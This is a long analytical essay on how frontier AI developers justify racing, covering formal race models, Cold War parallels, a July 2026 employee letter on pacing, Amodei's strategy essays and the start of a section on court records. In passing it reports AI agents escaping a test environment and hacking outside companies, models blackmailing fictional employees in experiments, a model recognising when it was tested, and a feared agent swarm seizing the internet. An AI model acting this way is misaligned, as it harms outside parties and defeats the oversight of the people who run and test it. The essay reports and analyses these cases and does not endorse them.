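But uncertainty also weakens the case for racing. If a company can't tell whether racing raises or lowers the risk, it can't claim that racing is necessary. Its leaders may still have to act on a hunch if they can't wait for better evidence. They can then disclose that they are acting on a hunch and say whose it is.

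The company may also be able to compare racing with abstaining without knowing how large the risks are. If every risk in the worked example were half as large, abstaining would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and racing 8.75%, so racing would still be better. A company with evidence that it would be about twice as careful as its rival, but no idea of the true scale of the risks, can publish that evidence without estimating the overall risk.

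Uncertainty about haste is more damaging. Suppose the company thinks the hurried rival's risk is between 22% and 35%. The total risk of racing is then between 16% and 22.5%, a range that includes the 20% risk of abstaining. An honest company would have to say that it doesn't know whether racing lowers the risk and has decided to race anyway. That would be awkward to publish, but people in danger would have good reason to want to know it.

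Developers already disclose uncertain estimates. Signatories of the European code can describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" if they have no numbers, and they can give forecasts as ranges if they state their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic says that its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its released models. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A company could publish its view of the race in the same way, stating its doubts along with its conclusion.

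The reply is strongest for facts about rivals, who don't share their plans or private test results. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether its promises about competitors apply. But each developer knows a good deal about itself. If Anthropic and OpenAI each published an estimate of how much riskier its own work becomes when the other is close behind, each would have better evidence about its rival, and outsiders could check both companies' arguments for racing.

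## Whether candour would itself speed up the race

A developer could agree that an honest disclosure should contain all six items and still refuse to publish one because its rivals would read it. To explain why it races, a company has to say that it expects AI to be enormously powerful, that somebody may build it soon, and that whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next. A competitor that reads this may hurry, and a government that had paid AI little attention may start its own programme.

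The risk that candour would speed up the race is a better excuse for silence than embarrassment or commercial advantage, because the company can say that silence protects the people it keeps uninformed. Candour could also make a true necessity claim false. In the worked comparison, racing lowered the total risk if the rival sped up a little but raised it if the rival sped up a lot, and publishing the comparison might make the rival speed up a lot.

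### A rival's choice in numbers

Suppose that a rival gets nothing from restraint. It races if

added chance of winning × prize > added risk of catastrophe × loss.

In an example with invented numbers, the rival thinks racing adds 30 percentage points to its chance of winning a prize worth 100, and 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000.

| What the rival believes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
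|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | Races |
| The risk is twice as high | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 | Stops |
| The risk is twice as high and the prize is 150 | 0.3 × 150 = 45 | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 | Races |

If a warning only doubles the rival's estimate of the risk, the rival doesn't race. If the warning also convinces the rival that the prize is worth more than about 133, the rival still races.

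But in the last row the rival was already racing before the disclosure, so candour didn't start the race, and the rival's expected net gain has fallen from 10 to 5. Candour could start a race only if the rival had been holding back. For example, if the rival already believed in the 4% risk and learned from the disclosure only that the prize was worth 150, it would begin to race.

A developer that justifies racing by claiming that rivals will build powerful AI regardless can't consistently argue that its own candour would cause them to build it. The developer can still worry that candour would make its rivals hastier or attract new ones, but it should then be able to say which rivals it has in mind and what they would learn.

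Rivals probably know about the prize already. A company worth over a trillion dollars can hardly hide that AI is valuable, and developers routinely describe its promise to investors and customers. The worst combination in this model occurs when a developer advertises the prize but keeps a high risk estimate to itself, because its rivals' expected gain rises to 45 while their expected loss stays at 20.

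Publishing the risk estimate might not help much either. It deters a rival only if the rival believes that its *own* work adds to the danger, and a company that hears that careless developers make AI dangerous will probably think it is careful. The rival may also fear what the leader would do after winning. If that fear leads it to value restraint at −15 instead of 0, it races even in the second row, where racing is worth −10. A developer that wants rivals to hold back therefore has to reassure them about its aims as well as warn them about the risk.

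### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the best-known formal argument that information can make a race more dangerous. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

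The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For each of three states of knowledge, the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

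With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

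With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more care because they expect to win anyway.

With public information, every team knows the capability of every other team. The leading team chooses a level of care s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes hardly any care when the second team is close behind.

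For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. When μ is high, public information is more dangerous than private information. With private information, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. With public information, two excellent teams will also cut corners if they know they are nearly level. But private information is more dangerous in the third row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in such cases and to keep it secret when capability or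 enmity is high.

Adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster, from 42% with two teams to 67% with five, when enmity is 1, μ is 2 and information is public. A disclosure that attracted three new companies could therefore do a lot of harm, even if existing companies learned nothing from it.

This supports the case for silence less than it may seem to, because the information in the model is about capability. Every team in the model already knows how bad a disaster would be and how its own precautions affect the odds, so we can't use the model to predict what happens when a company publishes a risk estimate that its rivals had not considered. The leading developers also know a good deal about each other's capabilities, because anyone can test their released AI models. If they can still keep capability secrets that would be dangerous to reveal, those secrets are about models they have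 not released.

### How much a small lead is worth

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. They model two states competing for a dangerous military technology, and add a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

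e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1, and a 95% chance when m is 6.

Public information is more dangerous than private information only when leads are highly decisive. In one example with high enmity, it becomes more dangerous at about m = 6. Below that value, luck matters enough that a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows that its rival is equally capable. Public information can also reveal a wide gap, which gives both states less reason to compete. Knowing nobody's capability, including one's own, is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but a company can't avoid knowing how good its own researchers are.

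The case for silence depends partly on whether a small lead in AI would be decisive, which is disputed. The American government's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race and says the United States must win. But an article in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that weapons technology has historically spread to other countries capable of building it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as closer to the Action Plan, since the company expects to lose unless it achieves AI that builds better AI. If Anthropic is right, it could be dangerous for a company to tell a close rival exactly how near it is to achieving this.

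Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster, as could happen if several companies released powerful models. Each side then has less reason to make its own technology safe, because its rival's accidents may harm it anyway. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the two sides know about each other, so staying silent doesn't remove this danger.

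### The missile gap

Secrecy can also speed up a race. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union hoped that the United States would think itself hopelessly behind in intercontinental missiles and give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. But instead of giving up, the Americans built faster. By 1961, when they learned that their estimates had been wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

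On this account, the Soviet Union might have avoided the American build-up if it had backed its claims with evidence. It had none, so it could only have admitted its weakness. It is uncertain whether that would have calmed the Americans. They had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built most of them after discovering that they had overestimated Soviet strength, so that mistake can't explain the whole build-up.

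But in the same month, the Soviet Union started the space race by openly demonstrating a real achievement. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States could see that it had underestimated its rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but now he hurried it, and the first American satellite followed within four months.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add two cases in which nobody raced. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, so its rivals didn't respond to it. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons, but they knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were and accepted a treaty instead. These four cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit its categories and each has other possible explanations.

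For AI, the missile gap is most useful as a warning against exaggerating a rival's strength. Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. An executive who tells legislators, without evidence, that China is about to win can lead them to overestimate China in the same way. AI developers are also easier to misjudge than missile forces. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

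### What a developer could disclose safely

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separates kinds of openness that the earlier model in *Racing to the Precipice* left out. Bostrom worries most about publishing code and scientific methods, because this could leave many developers close to the frontier at the critical time. Suppose a finished AI system needs another six months of work to make it controllable. A developer with a year's lead can do the work, but one with a month's lead may have to choose between safety and first place.

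He thinks openness about safety techniques is almost entirely good, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's values, goals and governance. Rivals who expect to share the benefits if someone else wins have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Openness about capabilities and expected progress has mixed effects, since it helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify the race.

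Most of an honest disclosure would fall on the safer side of this division. A rival gets no technical help from learning how likely a developer thinks catastrophe is, what its leaders want, which alternatives they rejected or what would make them stop. Some of this could slow rivals down. For instance, if a company says it would stop if others verifiably did, restraint becomes more attractive to them. The effect of disclosing motives is harder to predict, because an executive who admits wanting to dominate the industry may frighten competitors into working harder. But hiding that ambition would only delay that reaction until competitors noticed the ambition themselves.

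The riskiest thing to disclose is how close each developer is to building the technology. A company could publish a range of dates and tell a regulator in confidence if an unreleased model unexpectedly gained a dangerous ability. This would avoid most of the real danger from candour while keeping the argument for racing public. It would fail if the regulator's government responded by joining the race. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, noting that openness about capabilities would show a government exactly when it had to step in to control a leading project.

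How a developer describes the race matters too, because merely believing in a race can change what people do. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race, and includes corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict among the dangers. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge University also warn that the idea of an arms race can become self-fulfilling.

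Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei warned that authoritarian states might develop stronger AI than the United States. Amodei was explaining his company's position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, and he also mentioned their misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks. A Chinese official could take the warning about misuse as a reason for caution and the warning about authoritarian states as a reason to hurry. Amodei may sincerely believe both, and the public ought to hear them. But anyone who thinks candour speeds up races should be especially careful with the warning about authoritarian states, which AI leaders give freely.

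### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early copy had 1,171 signatories, and more people signed over the following days. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

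The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole frontier. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* stresses that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

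The letter combines the two messages in the last row of the model by telling rivals that a great prize may be near and that the danger is greater than they may have thought. It also shows a developer that would gladly slow down with others, but not alone, that senior people at its competitors feel the same way. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The model can't represent this effect because the rival in it chooses alone and has no option of a joint slowdown.

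The letter falls short of full candour about race reasoning, though, since it contains no estimates of risk and nothing about money or rejected alternatives. The signatories also disagreed with each other. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who didn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking.

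The companies' first responses were friendly, but none committed a company to slow down. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

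Candour may not be what brought rivals together, because they had another reason to be worried. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. By Altman's account, then, the breach caused the one actual pause. It may also have encouraged people to sign the letter, in which case the letter and the executives' statements had a common cause.

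No one can show that the letter made the race worse, either. The flurry of new models that autumn doesn't show it, because companies plan releases well in advance and Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public. To judge the letter's effect, we would need to know what the companies would have released without it. A record of an executive bringing forward a training run after reading the letter would be much better evidence than a count of new models.

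We also learn little from the letter about Chinese developers, the rivals American leaders mention most often. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* lists signatories from seven companies, none of them Chinese. If Chinese developers took the letter as a sign that automated AI research was near and decided to speed up, the replies from California would not show it.

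The same problems affect any conclusion drawn from responses to Amodei's September essay on the pace of AI. OpenAI and Altman had accepted in July that the world might need to slow AI down, so they could agree with Amodei without having changed their minds. Governments also had their own reasons to act. Goldstein reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A rival's response would be stronger evidence if the rival gave up something valuable that it had not already offered and said that Amodei's reasons had persuaded it.

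## AI leaders' strategy essays as public justifications

Several heads of frontier developers have published essays on where AI is going and what their companies plan to do about it. These essays are the fullest public account of why these leaders race. Executives also control them more completely than any other form of disclosure, because no law prescribes the contents and no committee asks follow-up questions.

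### Justification and advocacy

An advocate presents only what supports a conclusion, while someone who justifies a decision also gives the audience what it would need to reject that decision. This sense of "justify" is wider than Austin's, since a person can justify an act this way and still admit that it wronged someone.

A justification answers the best objections, including those of people who think the company should not be building AI at all. It commits its author to claims that could turn out to be false. It also addresses the people who bear the risk, who may want quite different things than investors or the company's home government do. Advocacy isn't necessarily dishonest. A barrister may sincerely believe the client is innocent, but the jury also hears the prosecution, whereas people who read a chief executive's essay often don't hear the opposing case.

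### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that society could not and should not stop AGI development forever, because the benefits were so great. He wrote that some people thought the risks were fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He said little about rivals, except that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, like a misaligned AI, could do grievous harm. He gave more detail on how OpenAI restrained its own profit motive. It had capped its investors' returns so that the hope of unlimited profit would not tempt it to release something catastrophic, and a nonprofit could overrule its commercial interests. Altman also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

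OpenAI gave up its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025, so anyone who had trusted the argument because of the cap would have to judge it again.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gave a different reason for building dangerous systems. It argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. It described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm". Because the signs might be hard to spot, the company said it should assume it might be in this scenario until it had good evidence otherwise.

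This was a kind of stopping condition, and it made the case for building depend on a fact that could turn out either way. Anthropic also described trying an alternative to racing. It trained its first Claude model in 2022 but did not release it publicly until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### Altman and Zuckerberg in 2025

Altman wrote quite differently two years later. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he announced that "the takeoff has started" and described a future of abundant intelligence and energy that would feel surprisingly ordinary. He wanted developers to solve alignment, which means getting AI to act on what people really want, and then distribute superintelligence widely. But he didn't say what OpenAI would do if alignment proved too difficult. He also named no rivals, so the essay doesn't explain why OpenAI in particular had to build the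 technology.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did describe a worse builder. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, whereas Meta would give people their own AI to pursue their own aims. This resembles the second premise of the necessity claim, but the harm he feared was economic dependence, not catastrophe. He mentioned other dangers only briefly, as "novel safety concerns". He also predicted that glasses would become people's main computing devices, but did not mention that Meta sells them.

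The closest statement from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), which its safety researchers wrote with a co-founder, Shane Legg. It sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, and explains how the laboratory works on them. It mainly describes a research programme and largely takes for granted that Google will build AGI.

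### Amodei's necessity argument

Amodei makes the most explicit necessity argument, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and considers what a national security adviser should fear from them. Near the end, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the essay's remedies more than its warnings.

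That explains why the world can't stop, but not why Anthropic should take part. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, supplies the missing step by describing the reasoning that led to the company's founding. The two essays together give this argument:

1. Powerful AI is simple to build for anyone with enough data and computing power.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast".
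3. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. An authoritarian state that led in AI could repress its own people permanently and perhaps dominate the world.
5. A careful company that builds AI can leave the world with less risk than if the company did not exist.
6. With the right choices, developers can make the remaining risk very small.

Amodei supports the first premise with scaling laws, the observation, backed by a decade of results, that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. But in answer to a different objection, he also says that training costs so much that all AI systems may derive from a very small number of base models. If only a few companies can afford to train those models, governments have only a few companies to regulate, even if the recipe is simple.

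The second premise gets one sentence and no evidence. It is plausible, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are about equally capable. But the companies reached that point while competing with each other, so the similarity doesn't show how fast OpenAI would have moved alone. Amodei conceded in November that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

For the third premise, he points to AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement, and says he can't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. Yet he makes an exception for biological weapons, reasoning that dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks either. The exception might grow if their rulers came to fear losing control of AI as much as they fear a plague. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the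 Future of Life Institute that supports this. In one case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but a reduced supply of chips doesn't stop it.

Amodei's evidence about rivals, the third premise, also supports less than it seems to. It is a reason not to stop forever, but it doesn't justify the pace at which American companies were moving in January. Amodei says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and Anthropic, in its scenarios for the two countries in 2028, writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. A country with a lead can slow down for a while without losing it. Amodei accepts this, and proposes that democracies deny China chips and "spend" the time on building more carefully.

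He argues most fully for the fourth premise. China already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI in repressing the Uyghurs. He also answers the objections that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-armed conqueror and that other countries could develop countermeasures. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include the last group.

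The fifth premise depends on what Amodei calls a Race to the Top, in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and the market pushes others to copy them. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals for the better, but not that the benefit outweighs the danger Anthropic adds by speeding them up.

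Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to run both races at once. If Anthropic can improve the industry from second place, it has an alternative to leading, much like the one it tried in 2022.

On the sixth premise, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei describes promising methods, such as looking inside models to learn why they behave as they do. But he also reports that Anthropic's models have blackmailed fictional employees in experiments, and that one model could tell when researchers were testing it. The methods might work, but that doesn't show that the remaining risk will be very small.

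Amodei's evidence is therefore strongest for the danger of authoritarian AI and weakest for the two premises that Anthropic's own participation depends on. Someone could accept the first four premises and still conclude that Anthropic should do safety research and push for regulation without building frontier models.

### From transparency to slowing down

In January, Amodei wanted laws to start with transparency. He thought governments should adopt limited rules while they learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, because rules impose costs on companies that doubt the danger and may be right. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes the critic Harlan Stewart, who objects that AI companies reverse the burden of proof by demanding definitive proof of disaster before they change course. In 2023, however, Anthropic itself said it should assume the worst scenario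 was possible until it had evidence against it. Amodei is right that regulation coerces people who may disagree with it, but racing also coerces people who may disagree with it.

By June, Anthropic's chief executive thought the evidence justified stricter laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied a legislative proposal from the company, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before anyone may fly them. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block models whose risks were unacceptable. His chief evidence was a danger Anthropic had helped create, since the company had built Claude Mythos Preview, the model he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

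In July, Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter on pacing. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

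Both reasons make AI look more dangerous, but neither makes authoritarian governments more likely to stop, and he had objected in January that they would not. His position has changed less than it seems, because in January he had already described using a lead over China to buy time. He also explains that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. If the extra time has only now become worth having, his opposition to a pause then is consistent with his support for slowing down today.

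Amodei's position on a full pause is harder to follow. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* that Amodei favoured pacing enforced by governments, or even a full pause. The New Indian Express describes the pause as the last of four levels of possible agreement with China. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He may have meant that nobody should pause without such an agreement, but readers can't tell what Anthropic would accept unless he says so.

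The November essay also outlines legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei had suggested such a limit in September and compared it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes part of this, admitting that companies might find ways around limits on their use of resources.

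Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Anthropic's only unilateral commitment in September was to let outsiders inspect its work, while any real slowdown depended on other companies and governments. That dependence follows from the claim that racing is necessary. Amodei says that since September Anthropic has taken the first voluntary steps towards following his proposed rules. A step that reduces Anthropic's lead even if no competitor follows would test his sincerity.

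### The six items compared

The table shows what the main essays include under each of the six items of an honest disclosure. A dash means the essay does not address that item.

| Essay | Rivals | Risk if it races | Risk if it abstains | Motive | Alternatives | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | An autocratic regime with a lead | Treats it as existential | – | Benefit to all, with capped returns | Limits on computing growth, perhaps later | Wants public standards |
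| Anthropic, 2023 | Competitive races in general | Three scenarios | Less safety research on frontier models | Safety research | Held back its first model | "Sound the alarm" if safety proves impossible |
| Altman, 2025 | – | Alignment still to solve | – | Abundance | – | – |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Companies that would automate all work | "Novel safety concerns" | Others replace people's work | Personal empowerment | Less open release | – |
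| Amodei, January 2026 | China first, then three other groups | "Our odds are good" | Others build "nearly as fast" | Calls money a "trap"; pledges 80% of wealth | Rejects stopping; wants chip controls | – |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Authoritarian states | Like aeroplanes now, perhaps nuclear materials later | – | A duty to be open about risk | Mandatory testing | Government could block a release |
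| Amodei, September 2026 | Authoritarian states | Possible takeover of the internet in 6–12 months | Authoritarian powers get AI | "Prudence over profit" | Joint slowdown | Seeks agreed limits |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Authoritarian states | Can become "very small" | Higher than with Anthropic | Medicine and other benefits | Rejects a pause; wants speed limits | Would stop if safe AI seemed impossible |

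The columns on risk are the least informative. "Our odds are good" could describe a 1% or a 20% chance of catastrophe, and people might accept the first but refuse the second. According to Infobae, one of Anthropic's heads of safety put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Amodei may have a lower figure in mind, or he may consider a 10% risk to be good odds.

Amodei discloses more about motive than Altman or Zuckerberg did in 2025. He writes that AI is so lucrative that societies find it hard to restrain, and that all of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion when the company listed, so if they keep the promise, they will together have about $30 billion left from those shares. Deciding where the other $120 billion goes would also give them a good deal of power.

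The stopping condition from November is the clearest in the table. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its rivals might carry on even then, so he evidently doesn't think that having worse rivals is enough to justify building AI. But the condition depends on what the company believes, and a company whose income comes from building AI has a strong reason not to conclude that nobody can build it safely. The condition would be much easier to check if Anthropic named the test results that would change its mind.

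### Objections and evidence

Amodei answers many objections. In January, he addressed the arguments that laboratory experiments trap models into misbehaving, that internet searches already reveal how to make biological weapons, and that unstable people would lack the patience to follow an AI's instructions for months. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha praises him for taking opposing arguments seriously and conceding where he might be wrong.

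He is least fair to people who are more worried than he is. He attributes some of their warnings to a "quasi-religious" way of thinking, and says their theory assumes an AI that obsessively pursues a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replies that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would still need resources and power to achieve them, and would be just as dangerous if none of those goals were human survival. These critics are also the most likely to say that Anthropic shouldn't build frontier models, so misdescribing them weakens his justification the most.

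To his credit, some of Amodei's claims can be tested. If no swarm of agents comes close to being able to seize the internet by September 2027, his warning will look exaggerated, although he said only that this "could" happen. His changes of position also count in his favour, because he said in January that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules, and he asked for such rules once he thought he had that evidence. But the new evidence has changed what he asks of governments and the industry as a whole, and Anthropic is still building frontier models.

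### Whether the proposals serve Anthropic

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere but can't believe the same of Altman or Elon Musk, the head of xAI. He still thinks Amodei puts commerce first, and describes him as "not worried enough to delay going public". The objection has force, because going public raises money for larger models and brings in shareholders who expect growth. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would have governments impose practices that the company already follows. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Quartz read even the January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

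Karpf overstates the case, though some of the proposals do help Anthropic. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and testing costs a company less if it already has the staff for it. But the power to block dangerous models would also apply to Anthropic's own, which are among the most capable. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from regulating further, and says complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic a great deal. California's transparency law, which the company supported, exempts smaller firms, so it doesn't raise their costs.

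Amodei also claims that Anthropic has made sacrifices for the sake of caution. In January, he wrote that the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. In November, he said that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. A company that lists only its sacrifices is advocating for itself, and to justify its record it would also have to describe the times when it chose revenue instead.

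A proposal that serves Anthropic may still be a good idea. Readers can judge a testing requirement by asking whether it would catch dangerous models, without deciding what Amodei wants. His motives matter much more when he makes claims they can't check, such as the claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk.

### Whom the essays address

Amodei often writes about humanity, but in June he wrote mainly about American policy and called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* also criticises his reasons for racing against China. Amodei answers that the coalition would be open to any country that met its standards, and that he would like the whole world to join eventually.

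Amodei's framing is a poor justification to offer people in China. He says that they are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no voice in what their government does. But they have no voice in what Anthropic does either. To justify himself to them, he would have to explain why they should accept danger from a company that wants to keep their country behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

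Amodei accepts a duty to the public. He wrote in June that AI leaders must be open about the risks, and that the resulting public concern is "democratic accountability working as it should". This meets much of what Thompson asks for, though public concern alone can't make a company stop.

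## Private reasoning revealed in court records and leaks

Private messages reveal some of what executives leave out of their strategy essays. Most of the available messages come from *Musk v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, and he now runs a competitor. Journalists obtained other documents, including two from Anthropic, through leaks.

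These leaders' private statements differ from their public ones in three main ways. Some leaders left out a motive, some described a risk differently to different people, and some concealed a plan.

### The lawsuit and its outcome

Musk first sued OpenAI early in 2024, and OpenAI responded by publishing old emails in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (March 2024) and *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (December 2024). Through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit has to hand over documents, Musk's lawyers also got private notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had written in 2017. Passages from the notes became public in January 2026 in newly unsealed court documents, as Swift (2026) reports in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*.

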